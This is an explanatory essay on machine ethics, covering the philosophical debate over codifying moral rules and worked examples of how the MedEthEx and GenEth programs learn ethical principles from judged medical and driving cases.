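# Learning Ethical Principles from Judged Cases

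## What is the codification problem, and how might learning from cases answer it?

Machine ethics is a research field that aims to build computer programs whose behaviour is ethically acceptable. A program needs precise instructions, but people have never managed to write down precisely what morality requires. Instead of writing the rules themselves, some researchers give a program descriptions of situations, along with what people judged right in each one, and have it infer the general pattern. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether morality has such precise rules at all.

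Here, a *case* is a description of a situation and the actions open to whoever faces it. A *verdict* is a judgment about which action in a case is right, or whether an action is permissible. A *principle* is a general statement about which actions are right, or what counts for or against them. The *codification problem* is that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to state what morality requires in a finite set of rules that someone could apply without further moral judgment.

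### One patient, several rules

A patient whose religious beliefs forbid medication refuses an antibiotic that would probably prevent complications that would not be severe. The patient understands the consequences of refusing. Should the doctor accept the decision or try again to change it? The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson use this case in their work on machine ethics. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), they say that medical ethicists would tell the doctor to accept the decision.

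That suggests a rule that doctors should accept a competent adult's refusal. But suppose the patient refuses because a cousin has said, wrongly, that the drug causes blindness. Most doctors would feel they should talk to this patient at least once more, so the rule gains an exception for refusals that rest on a mistake. If the mistake concerns a cream for a mild rash, though, a doctor who keeps arguing is a nuisance, so the exception needs its own exception for when little is at stake. Another patient might have an infection that could pass to a newborn at home, and the rule doesn't mention third parties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives this pattern, in which exceptions are common and exceptions to exceptions are not unusual, as the chief motivation for doubting moral principles.

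The drafter could use vaguer wording, such as "accept any refusal that is autonomous enough, given the stakes". This has no obvious counterexamples, but only because whoever applies it has to decide what is enough. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, considers a care robot that must decide whether to alert a patient's family. A rule might let it do so if the family is "appropriately concerned" about the patient's health. Graff writes that this high-level rule "just relocates the problem", because a programmer would also need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which families show in their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other ways.

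### McDowell's argument

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell gives the classic argument that the codification problem is permanent. He examines the view that a good person deduces what to do from a universal statement about how to behave and a fact about the situation at hand. That view works only if someone could write the universal statements down, and McDowell thinks no one could. However subtle the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This would happen even to people who had not changed their minds, because their view never fitted the formula. McDowell credits the idea to Aristotle, for whom generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part.

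So far this is an appeal to experience more than a proof. The longer part of the argument deals with the objection that moral judgments can't be consistent if they follow no formula. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and carries on correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008. The pupil's earlier answers were compatible with that continuation and with endless others, so no finite stretch of behaviour can show that a formula in the pupil's head is producing it. On McDowell's account, people go on in the same way because they share a background of interests and reactions, including a sense of what is similar to what. Arithmetic depends on this background as much as morality does, so the dependence is no reason to call moral judgment inconsistent.

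The reply removes one reason for thinking that there must be a moral code, but it does not show that there is none. "Add 2" is still a good rule for the series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) observes that if Wittgenstein's point did count against moral principles, it would count against principles wherever people apply concepts. A defender of Kant's ethics could accept a moral law that was no more vulnerable to this objection than the laws of logic.

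Martha Nussbaum, whose work Graff discusses alongside McDowell's, gives an argument against codification that is specific to ethics. Rules can mention only features that could recur, and some of what matters between friends, such as their history together, cannot recur. The argument is strong for friendship but weaker for a hospital ward, where doctor and patient often meet as strangers. Graff also allows that moral machines may be feasible in restricted, public domains.

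McDowell also describes how people acquire a moral outlook. Someone shows or tells a pupil what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, and the pupil then handles new ones. Nobody states a universal principle, and McDowell thinks it a mistake to suppose that the pupil guesses one. Other philosophers argue that whatever people can learn from a finite number of cases must be codifiable. McDowell's account offers some encouragement to anyone hoping to train a machine, because it means that learning from a few cases without a code is possible, at least for creatures who already share human reactions. But Graff argues that programs do not share those reactions and so may generalise from the same examples in ways nobody wanted.

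### Principles without a code

One can accept that morality resists codification and still believe in moral principles, as the British philosopher W. D. Ross did. *The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) lists several *prima facie duties*, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. They are to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return services, see that happiness goes to those who merit it, do good to others, improve oneself and avoid injuring anyone. Ross did not claim that the list was complete.

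Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, and could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. Preventing the accident is then their actual duty, but the promise still counts for something, and they owe the friend some amends. Ross imagines that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person who received it, and breaking it 1,001 units for somebody else. He thinks the one extra unit doesn't justify breaking the promise, but a much larger surplus might. He doesn't say how much larger, because he thinks there are no general rules for comparing the strength of duties. Promises tend to carry a lot of weight, and the duty not to harm tends to be stronger than the duty to help. Beyond these rough tendencies, Ross quotes Aristotle, who held that the decision rests with perception.

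Ross's theory gives a programmer no rule for choosing between conflicting duties. Anderson and Anderson describe someone about to leave to clean their elderly parents' gutters, as promised, when a friend calls from a broken-down car and mentions an old favour. Fidelity, beneficence and gratitude all apply, and Ross offers only intuition to choose between them. The Andersons argue that intuition is no help to a machine and not much help to people, whose intuitions differ and tend to favour whatever suits them.

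"Do not break promises" can be read in two ways. As a *total standard*, it means that every act of promise-breaking is wrong, so the verdict follows by deduction. As a *contributory standard*, it means only that breaking a promise counts against an action, though other things may count in its favour. Total standards cannot conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains, because if an act were right by one and wrong by another, one of them would be false. Ross's principles fit on a page, but they are contributory and often conflict, and he lacks the step from their contributions to a verdict.

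The philosopher Selim Berker calls this step a combinatorial function. It takes all the reasons present in a situation, along with the direction in which each one counts, and determines whether the actions are right or wrong. In these terms, the machine-learning proposal is to estimate the function from examples.

### Holism and the funny remark

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of moral principles, goes further than Ross and doubts even the contributory ones. His argument rests on *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature which counts for an action in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. In the standard example, a remark being funny is a reason to make it among friends. If the joke is offensive, its being funny may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that something else outweighs. In other company, it may be a reason to keep quiet. Particularists call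 the offensiveness a "defeater", a receptive audience an "enabler", and an overly gloomy mood an "intensifier", since it makes the joke more welcome than usual.

Holism leads Dancy to *particularism*, the view that moral judgment does not depend on principles. *Generalism* is the opposing view, that morality is best understood through principles. Particularism is often confused with the uncodifiability thesis, the weaker claim that no finite set of rules lists everything that matters and how it matters. Ross could accept that thesis and keep his seven duties. Chappell (2005), in a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, complains about this confusion and argues that particularism has to amount to more than the platitude that moral decisions are not mechanical.

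Holism does not by itself show that codification is impossible. The defeaters and enablers may follow a pattern that we could write down, for instance that funniness counts in favour of a remark when the remark is inoffensive and the audience receptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant may have treated happiness this way, as counting in favour of an action only when the moral law permits that way of getting it. Dancy replies that under holism any such pattern would be a "cosmic accident". That doesn't seem to follow, because whether the pattern is an accident depends on what goodness is, and holism leaves that open. A machine ethics program cannot represent the funny remark if it gives every feature one fixed weight, but it might if it can make the effect of one feature depend on others.

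Some principles explain why actions are right, and others guide people who have to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to advice about the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is useless as a guide, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" is a decent guide but explains very little. Similarly, a program might well learn a rule that guides doctors reliably without capturing what makes their decisions right. People can use a guide that takes some judgment to apply, but a machine can do so only if something supplies that judgment, so codification is a harder demand on machines than on people.

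### From agreed cases to a principle

The proposal to learn from cases starts from the observation that people who argue from different moral and religious premises can still reach the same conclusion. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, make this point about bioethics policy. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw it happen while he was on the staff of a US national commission on research with human subjects. The commissioners could agree on a judgment but not on the reasons for it. Toulmin and Albert Jonsen later defended case-based ethics in *The Abuse of Casuistry*, which argues that moral understanding lies in recognizing clear examples of, say, cruelty or kindness.

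If verdicts are easier to get than rules, it makes sense to collect verdicts and look for the rule afterwards. Anderson and Anderson did this for cases where a patient refuses treatment, using a learning program, and they put the rule it found into an advice system called MedEthEx. They say they chose medical ethics partly because it has more consensus than other areas. They think machines should probably not act at all where ethicists disagree.

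They took the idea from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) begins by choosing the judges. They need ordinary intelligence, knowledge of the world, a willingness to reconsider and the ability to imagine other people's interests. Rawls does not choose them for their principles, since that would make the procedure circular. He then filters their judgments. A judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the outcome, must have looked into the facts and must feel certain. Competent judges must also have decided similar cases the same way at other times. Hypothetical cases do not count, which would rule out many of the dilemmas in philosophy books. The judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying a moral principle, because the verdict could not then fairly test that principle.

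The next step is to find what Rawls calls an explication of these judgments, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same cases to reach the judges' verdict in each one. The principles need not describe how the judges actually reasoned. They should be as simple as possible, since a separate principle for every case would gain nothing. These requirements are close to a specification for a learning program, but Rawls also wants the principles to be in ordinary language that an average person can grasp.

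A more important difference is that Rawls lets the principles correct the judgments. He observes that people often blame others for traits those people could not have changed, and that many withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a rule they accept. He later developed this into *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting both principles and verdicts on cases until they agree. In the narrow version, principles have to match the initial judgments, with only minor corrections. The wide version, which Rawls preferred, also includes rival principles, philosophical arguments and background theories, and everything in it is open to revision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. An ordinary learning program does less than even the narrow version, because it treats the verdicts as fixed and adjusts only the generalisation.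 It may allow a few exceptions on statistical grounds, but people still have to notice when a verdict was morally mistaken.

### What a learner does with its cases

A *training case* is a case that the learner receives with its verdict. The case is often a list of *features*, properties such as the degree of harm or the patient's understanding, rather than a story. A *generalisation* is whatever the learner then uses to produce verdicts on new cases. It can be a written rule or a large set of numbers.

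Suppose a program receives two training cases in which a patient refuses treatment. In the first, the patient understands everything and risks only slight harm, and the verdict is to accept the refusal. In the second, the patient is confused and may die, and the verdict is to try again to persuade them. Both "try again when the patient is confused" and "try again when the patient may die" fit these cases. But the two rules give different verdicts for a clear-headed patient who refuses life-saving treatment, a case where a doctor would want advice.

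More cases help, but cases alone don't settle the verdict on any combination of features that the program hasn't seen. Three yes-or-no features allow eight combinations, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning one of two verdicts to each. Training cases that cover four of the combinations rule out all but 2⁴ = 16 of these assignments. For each unseen combination, eight of the remaining assignments give "accept" and the other eight give "try again".

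When several generalisations fit the same cases, the choice between them depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one to the others. A preference for short rules is one example, and Rawls's demand for simplicity plays the same part in his procedure. "Bias" here does not imply prejudice. A learner without inductive bias could only remember its training cases. In a machine, inductive bias plays the role that McDowell gives to the shared human sense of similarity, but it comes from the program's design and may not match the human sense.

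One view is that learning from cases avoids the codification problem. People supply verdicts they are sure of, the program finds the pattern, and nobody has to write the rules or even be able to. The pattern need not be a stated rule. The philosopher Marcello Guarini, for example, trained a neural network to classify moral cases without giving it any principles. The other view is that learning only moves the problem, because the judgment that used to go into writing rules now goes into picking the cases, describing them and deciding whose verdicts to trust.

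## How can a program derive a rule from a few judged cases?

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that produces rules in logic, so a person can read them and a program can apply them to new cases by deduction. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991, and the Andersons later used it to build MedEthEx.

### Clauses, completeness and consistency

*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains the method with a toy problem about happiness. Alice and Bob are Lego builders, while Claire and Dave are estate agents. Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Only Alice is happy. The learner must find a rule for who is happy, so Alice is its one *positive example* and the other three are *negative examples*. The facts about jobs and Lego are its *background knowledge*.

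The learner's hypothesis consists of one or more *Horn clauses*, each with one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold, as in "a person is happy if that person is a Lego builder and enjoys Lego". If several clauses have the same conclusion, it is enough to meet the conditions of one of them.

A hypothesis *covers* an example if the example follows from the hypothesis and the background knowledge together. A hypothesis is *complete* if it covers every positive example, and *consistent* if it covers no negative one. "Lego builders are happy" is complete because it covers Alice, but inconsistent because it also covers Bob. "Estate agents are happy" is neither complete nor consistent, because it misses Alice and covers Claire and Dave. The clause with two conditions covers only Alice, so it is both complete and consistent.

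A top-down learner starts with a hypothesis that is too general and narrows it. Here it could start from "everyone is happy", which covers all four people. Adding the condition "is a Lego builder" removes Claire and Dave, and adding "enjoys Lego" removes Bob. No negative examples remain, so the clause is finished. If this clause had missed another happy person, the learner would have needed a second clause. A bottom-up learner starts with a hypothesis that is too specific and broadens it.

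Without restrictions, a program would have infinitely many hypotheses to search, so the designer limits them, for example by capping the number of variables in a clause. These limits are part of the learner's inductive bias. Designers also have to allow for mislabelled examples, so many programs look for a hypothesis that covers as many positive and as few negative examples as possible, rather than requiring a perfect fit. Aleph's default score, for example, is the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative ones.

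The method can work with very few examples, sometimes only one, which helps in a field where agreed verdicts are scarce. It can also learn comparisons. Cropper and Dumančić describe how King and colleagues used it for drug design in 1992. Each positive example was a pair of drugs in which the first was more active, and each negative example was a pair in which the first was less active. From these pairs, the program learned rules for when one drug is more active than another. MedEthEx compares actions in much the same way. The technique is still in use, and *XAI-LAW* (2026) draws on it in a tool for modelling and learning legal decisions.

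### The moral reasoner

Researchers were expressing moral judgments in this kind of logic well before MedEthEx. *A Rule Based Model of Judging Harm-doing* (Shultz, 1990) describes a program meant to simulate how ordinary people, from about age five up, judge someone who may have harmed another person. Under one rule, the accused is morally responsible if they produced the harm, their action was neither accidental nor forced, the harm was foreseeable, and nothing else intervened to cause it. Shultz took the rules from a psychological theory and wrote them by hand.

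The program's judgments of blame agreed with the final court decision in 84% of 95 English and American cases. They agreed with the actual decision in 97% of 58 cases that anthropologists had recorded in non-literate cultures, most of which were much simpler. The program disagreed with the court in a 1947 Louisiana case, in which a negligent driver caused a crash that left a man injured and delirious from shock. A passer-by who came to help handed the man a pistol that was lying on the floor, and the man shot the passer-by. The court held the driver liable, but the program did not, because it treated the shooting as an unforeseeable intervening cause.

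Shultz then reversed the output of the rules, one at a time. For most rules, agreement with the courts fell to around 35%, but for the rules about the accused's state of mind it stayed at around 83%. Intention, recklessness and negligence each show that a harm was no accident, so when one of these rules was wrong, another compensated for it. This makes it harder to infer rules from verdicts, since a program with a badly wrong rule about intention can match the courts almost as well as the original.

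*Moral Reasoner Domain* (Shultz and Daley, 1994) turned this work into a data set for machine learning, with 202 cases, 102 guilty and 100 not guilty, and a Horn-clause theory of guilt. Its 23 features include whether the accused was careful and whether a less harmful act would have achieved the same goal. James Wogulis used the set in a dissertation on repairing faulty logical theories, and a converted version appears in *Learning Examples*, the test problems for DL-Learner, a later logic-based learner. The theory of guilt came before this data set, whereas the Andersons started with verdicts and had no theory of how to combine the duties behind them.

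### One dilemma and three duties

The team had first tried a theory that needs no learning. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an earlier program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely it is. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results for each action. A very likely slight pleasure counts for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and a somewhat likely great one for 0.5 × 2 = 1. Jeremy then selects the action with the highest total. But a theory of this kind can justify killing one person to save five, so the team turned to prima facie duties.

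MedEthEx handles only the dilemma of whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves three of the four duties in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, all except justice.

- *Nonmaleficence* is the duty not to cause harm. An action scores −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm to the patient that the health worker could have prevented, −1 for some harm, 0 if harm is not at stake, and +1 or +2 if it will probably prevent some or severe harm.
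- *Beneficence* is the duty to do good. Its scale works the same way, with improvements to the patient's quality of life in place of harm.
- *Respect for autonomy* scores −1 for trying again. Accepting scores +2 if the health worker believes that the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A fully autonomous refusal is one that the patient makes with enough understanding, free of outside pressures such as lack of money, and free of inner ones such as pain or irrational fear.

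Harm has three possible levels, benefit has three and autonomy has two, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The team trained the program on four of them.

In case 1, a patient with an infection that will probably be fatal refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The refusal is fully autonomous, so the verdict is to accept it. In case 2, a patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a medicine that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours that it is unsafe. This refusal is not fully autonomous, but too little is at stake to justify arguing.

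In case 3, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give a few more months of fairly painless life. The patient ignores the evidence and believes the cancer has gone, so the doctor should try again to persuade them. In case 4, a patient has a large benign growth on the face, which has damaged their career and social life. Surgery would be simple and safe, but the patient is resigned to being an outcast, which the doctor attributes to depression. The doctor should try to persuade this patient too.

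A *duty differential* is how much better or worse one action serves a duty than the other. In the table below, each triple gives nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy in that order, and the last column is the right action's values minus the wrong action's.

| Case | Verdict | Try again | Accept | Duty differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | Accept | (+2, +2, −1) | (−2, −2, +2) | (−4, −4, 3) |
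| 2. Virus | Accept | (0, +1, −1) | (0, −1, +1) | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3. Chemotherapy | Try again | (+1, +1, −1) | (−1, −1, +1) | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4. Facial growth | Try again | (0, +2, −1) | (0, −2, +1) | (0, 4, −2) |

A negative number means that the duty favours the wrong action. In case 1, accepting the refusal is right even though it is four points worse on harm, four points worse on benefit and only three points better on autonomy.

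### The case against fixed weights

An obvious way to combine the duties would be to give each one a weight and add up the weighted differentials. Anderson and colleagues rejected this because they thought linear weights could not express how the duties relate to each other. On their own numbers they were right, and a little algebra is enough to show it. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The right action wins in all four cases only if

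- 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b* (case 1)
- *a* > *b* (case 2)
- *n* + *b* > *a* (case 3)
- 2*b* > *a* (case 4)

Case 3 implies that 4*n* + 4*b* is more than 4*a*. Case 1 then requires 3*a* to be more than 4*a*, which is impossible unless *a* is negative. A negative *a* would be strange, since respecting autonomy would then count against an action. Cases 2 and 4 also rule it out, because they require *b* to be less than *a* but more than half of *a*, which is impossible when *a* is negative.

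The problem is that autonomy is outweighed in case 3 but prevails in case 1, even though harm and benefit both double between the two cases and the autonomy differential grows only from two points to three. This is partly an artefact of the scale, which gives a fully autonomous refusal just one point more than a confused one. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.25 for nonmaleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would give the right verdict in all 18 cases. So the four cases show only that duties can't be added up on this particular scale.

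A programmer who picks +10 has arguably already decided that full autonomy always wins, whereas MedEthEx had to learn this from case 1. This seems to favour the logical version.

The team had other reasons for choosing logic. Nobody knew how duties relate to one another. For example, the relationships might or might not be transitive, meaning that if one duty outranks a second and the second outranks a third, the first also outranks the third. Logic doesn't require assuming an answer to such questions. It also lets a program check a principle for contradictions, and lets people read the principle and add background knowledge.

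*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) assigns numerical weights to facts about the situation, but not to principles. Principles are assumptions that support arguments for one action or another, and these arguments can attack each other. In the implemented version, an attack is as strong as the weakest fact behind it. The system shows the user the possible resolutions of a conflict, with a measure of how serious a violation each would involve, and the user chooses. This avoids ranking duties in advance, but leaves the user to make the decision that MedEthEx was built to make.

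### From four cases to four clauses

MedEthEx learns a relation called "supersedes", which holds when the first of two actions is ethically preferable to the second. Each training case gives a positive example. Swapping the two actions gives a negative example, because the worse action does not supersede the better one. The swap reverses the sign of each value, so the four negative examples are (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2).

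The program starts from the hypothesis that every action supersedes every other, and then narrows it. Each clause sets a lower limit on each of the three differentials. Differentials run from −4 to 4, so a limit of −4 is no limit at all. MedEthEx learned four clauses:

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Training case it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least −4 | at least −4 | at least 3 | 1: (−4, −4, 3) |
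| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 | 2: (0, −2, 2) |
| 3 | at least 1 | at least −4 | at least −2 | 3: (2, 2, −2) |
| 4 | at least −4 | at least 3 | at least −2 | 4: (0, 4, −2) |

Each training case meets all three limits of its clause. None of the four negative examples satisfies any clause, so the hypothesis is complete and consistent.

The limits follow from the examples. Clause 3, for instance, has to cover (2, 2, −2). It must exclude the negative example (4, 4, −3), which is higher on harm and beneficence, so only a limit on autonomy can exclude it, and that limit has to be −2. The clause must also exclude (0, 2, −2), which differs from case 3 only on harm. The harm limit therefore has to be above 0, and the loosest whole number is 1. These two limits also exclude the other two negative examples, so beneficence needs no limit. The same reasoning yields the other three clauses.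 In each clause, the limits are the loosest that admit the training case and exclude all four negative examples.

### Covering the other fourteen cases

Clause 1 covers all nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous, and the verdict in each is to accept. The other nine cases, where the refusal is not fully autonomous, come out like this:

| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
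|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | Accept (clause 2) | Accept (clause 2) | Try again (clause 4) |
| **Some harm** | Try again (clause 3) | Try again (clause 3) | Try again (clause 3) |
| **Severe harm** | Try again (clause 3) | Try again (clause 3) | Try again (clause 3) |

Clause 2 therefore adds two cases to the nine from clause 1, clause 3 adds six, and clause 4 adds only the case that produced it, for a total of 18. Under this rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if any harm or a large loss of benefit is at stake. Anderson and colleagues report that the rule gives the correct answer in all 14 cases the program had not seen.

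Most of those answers needed little learning. If an action is right in a training case, and every duty favours it at least as strongly in a new case, it should be right there too. The team calls this a commonsense inference. For example, if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal when death is likely, the doctor should also accept one when the worst outcome is a rash. A program that used only this inference would get 12 of the 14 unseen cases right.

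The two remaining cases are refusals that are not fully autonomous, with some harm at stake in one, severe harm in the other, and no benefit in either. Case 3 doesn't settle them because it involves both harm and benefit. MedEthEx covers them because its inductive bias is to limit as few duties as possible. Clause 3 didn't need a limit on beneficence, so the program added none, which is in effect a guess that harm alone is enough. The team describes this sort of extension as "somewhat speculative" when discussing clause 2, and says that the program would revise a clause if it turned out to cover a negative example.

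The team says the learned principle supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good, because any harm justifies a challenge, while a benefit must be large to justify one. But the four training cases also fit a rule that treats harm and benefit alike, such as "challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the levels of harm and benefit add up to at least 2". The two rules give different answers only in the case with some harm and no benefit. The program's bias produced the asymmetry there, and the ethicists' verdict later confirmed it. So the support for Ross comes more from that verdict than from the training cases.

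The verdicts on the unseen cases were not a very independent test either. The team relied for the correct answers to this dilemma on a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, *Deciding for Others*, and on its own ethicist, whose views it took to reflect a general consensus. The experiment shows that a program can recover a compact, readable rule from a well-chosen fraction of one consistent set of judgments. It does not show whether other ethicists would judge the cases the same way. And with only 18 cases, an ethicist could have judged them all and put the answers in a table.

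Beyond those 18 cases the clauses are much less reliable. The three differentials can form 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations, and in some of them the principle contradicts itself. For example, two actions might respect autonomy equally, with the first one point better on harm and the second one point better on benefit. The differentials are (1, −1, 0) when the first action is compared with the second, and (−1, 1, 0) when the second is compared with the first. Both satisfy clause 2, so each action supersedes the other. This can't happen in the treatment dilemma, where the two actions' autonomy scores always differ by at least two points, but it could if someone reused the principle elsewhere. More training cases might remove the contradiction.

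Even within the dilemma, someone has to supply the numbers. The program's interface asks the user questions and converts the answers into duty levels, using knowledge that the team obtained from ethicists. The hard part of a real case may be deciding whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and that decision is made before the clauses apply. The program also has no number for harm to anyone but the patient, so it treats an infection that could spread to a newborn at home the same as one that could not.

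In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues later presented an adviser for a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions, not just refusals of treatment. The Andersons went on to build GenEth, which can start learning without a complete list of duties.

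## Can a program also find out which features of a case matter?

MedEthEx started with three duties that its makers took from a textbook of medical ethics. Assisted driving has no such textbook. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) proposed that a program could also learn the features and duties, through a dialogue with ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that does this, a "general ethical dilemma analyzer" for any domain. They published an extended account in 2018.

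### What GenEth starts with

GenEth starts with no features or duties at all, only a format for recording them.

- A *feature* is an ethically relevant property of an action, such as harm. A whole number records its degree, positive if the property is present and negative if it is absent.
- A *duty* is an obligation to maximise or minimise one feature. Its number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. An action with a harm of 2 therefore scores −2 on the duty to minimise harm.
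- An *action* is a list of duty scores and nothing else.
- A *case* is the list of duty differentials between two actions. As in MedEthEx, each positive case comes with a negative one, its mirror image with the signs reversed.
- A *principle* has the same form as MedEthEx's, a set of clauses with lower limits on the differentials.

A case in this sense contains much less detail than a described situation, since the program treats two quite different stories as the same case if they have the same differentials.

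The ethicist enters a situation, says which action is right and names the features involved. GenEth then infers a duty to maximise each feature that is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, and a duty to minimise any other feature. The Andersons keep time and probability out of the principle. How soon a harm will come and how likely it is can change a feature's value, but other parts of the system calculate that.

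### Learning from four driving cases

The example in the 2014 paper is about whether a car's automated control should take over from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. The ethicist supplied six cases and eventually five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The numbers below are the duty differentials in favour of the right action.

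| Case | Verdict | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of lane on an empty road | Take over | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take over | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
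| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Taking over always scores −1 on autonomy and leaving the driver alone always scores +1, so the autonomy differential is always 2 or −2. Some other scores look odd. For instance, the harm differential is twice as large for the hay bale as for the pedestrian.

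When the ethicist enters case 1, the program includes three duties: collision, lane and autonomy. Scores run from −1 to 1, so differentials run from −2 to 2 and a lower limit of −2 excludes nothing. GenEth begins with the single clause (−2, −2, −2), under which every action is preferable to every other. This covers case 1, (0, 0, 2), but also its mirror image, (0, 0, −2). Raising the autonomy limit by one point excludes the mirror image and gives the principle (−2, −2, −1), under which an action is preferable unless it is two points worse on autonomy.

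Case 2 breaks this principle because taking over from the weaving driver is right even though it is two points worse on autonomy. GenEth goes back to (−2, −2, −2) and raises the limits again. Setting the lane and autonomy limits to −1 excludes the two mirror images, but it also excludes case 2 itself, so the program keeps that clause for case 1 and adds a second for case 2. It cannot raise the autonomy limit in the second clause because case 2 has the lowest possible autonomy differential, so it raises the lane limit to 1. The resulting clauses are (−2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, −2). An action is preferable if it is at most one point worse on each of lane and autonomy, or if it is better on lane.

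With case 3, the ethicist adds speed and harm to the list of features. The principle does not change, because its first clause already covers the case and neither clause covers the case's mirror image.

Case 4 adds no features, but the ethicist decides that collision and harm need scores from −2 to 2, so their differentials now run from −4 to 4. The mirror image of case 4 is (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4). It meets the first clause's limits on lane and autonomy, so GenEth excludes it by also requiring a harm differential of at least −3. Case 4 itself fits neither existing clause, so GenEth adds a third, which requires only that the action be at least one point better on collision.

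A third clause about harm would have fitted the four cases just as well, and the choice matters in case 6, where the driver is about to hit a person. Taking over has the differentials (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), which satisfy none of the three clauses learned from the four cases, because the ethicist scored this accident as harm to a person and gave it zero for collision. Leaving the driver alone has (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), which satisfies the first clause because it is no worse on lane, better on autonomy and only two points worse on harm. The four-case principle would therefore let the driver hit the person, an error that learning from case 6 corrects.

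### How contradictions reveal missing features

In this walk-through, the ethicist names each new feature when entering a case. GenEth can also show that a feature is missing. If two cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, either a verdict is wrong or the descriptions leave something out. The Andersons say the omission may be a feature that only one of the cases has, or a difference in the degree to which both have the same feature, which a wider range of scores would reveal.

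Suppose the ethicist in the driving example had never thought of speed or harm. Case 5, the reckless speeder, would then be (0, 0, −2), and its mirror image would be (0, 0, 2), which is the same as case 1. No set of clauses can both cover and exclude (0, 0, 2), so the ethicist has to say what distinguishes a driver who changes lane safely from one who is far over the limit, and speed is the obvious answer.

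Suppose the ethicist now adds speed but scores all speeding alike. Leaving the hospital driver in case 3 alone is two points better on autonomy and two points worse on speed than taking over. The scores are the same for the reckless speeder, yet the verdicts are opposite. Either of two changes would remove this contradiction. The ethicist could add a feature for harm, because somebody's life may depend on getting to the hospital, or score reckless speeding as 2 and ordinary speeding as 1. The two changes lead to different principles. With the finer scale alone, the system would stop a driver rushing to hospital at very high speed. With the harm feature alone, it would take over from anyone slightly over the limit. The ethicist in the 2014 paper made both changes.

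The program can prove that a description is inadequate, but a person has to say what is missing. This is still useful because people often have firm verdicts on two cases without having worked out the difference between them, and a contradiction makes them work it out. The Andersons add that when ethicists disagree, the format shows whether the disagreement is about which features are present, their degree or their relative weight.

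The format also limits what GenEth can learn even when no two cases have identical descriptions. If a negative case does at least as well as a positive case on every duty, any clause that covers the positive case also covers the negative one. Under this format, doing better by a duty can never make an action worse, so the format cannot represent features that count for an action in one case and against it in another.

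Contradictions arise only between cases that somebody has entered, which is a larger gap. MedEthEx had no number for harm to anyone but the patient. GenEth would expose that omission if an ethicist entered two refusals of treatment that were alike in harm, benefit and autonomy, but judged them differently because a newborn was at risk of infection in only one. But an ethicist who thinks of entering that pair probably already knows that the newborn matters. GenEth's help system does suggest kinds of case that might refine the principle.

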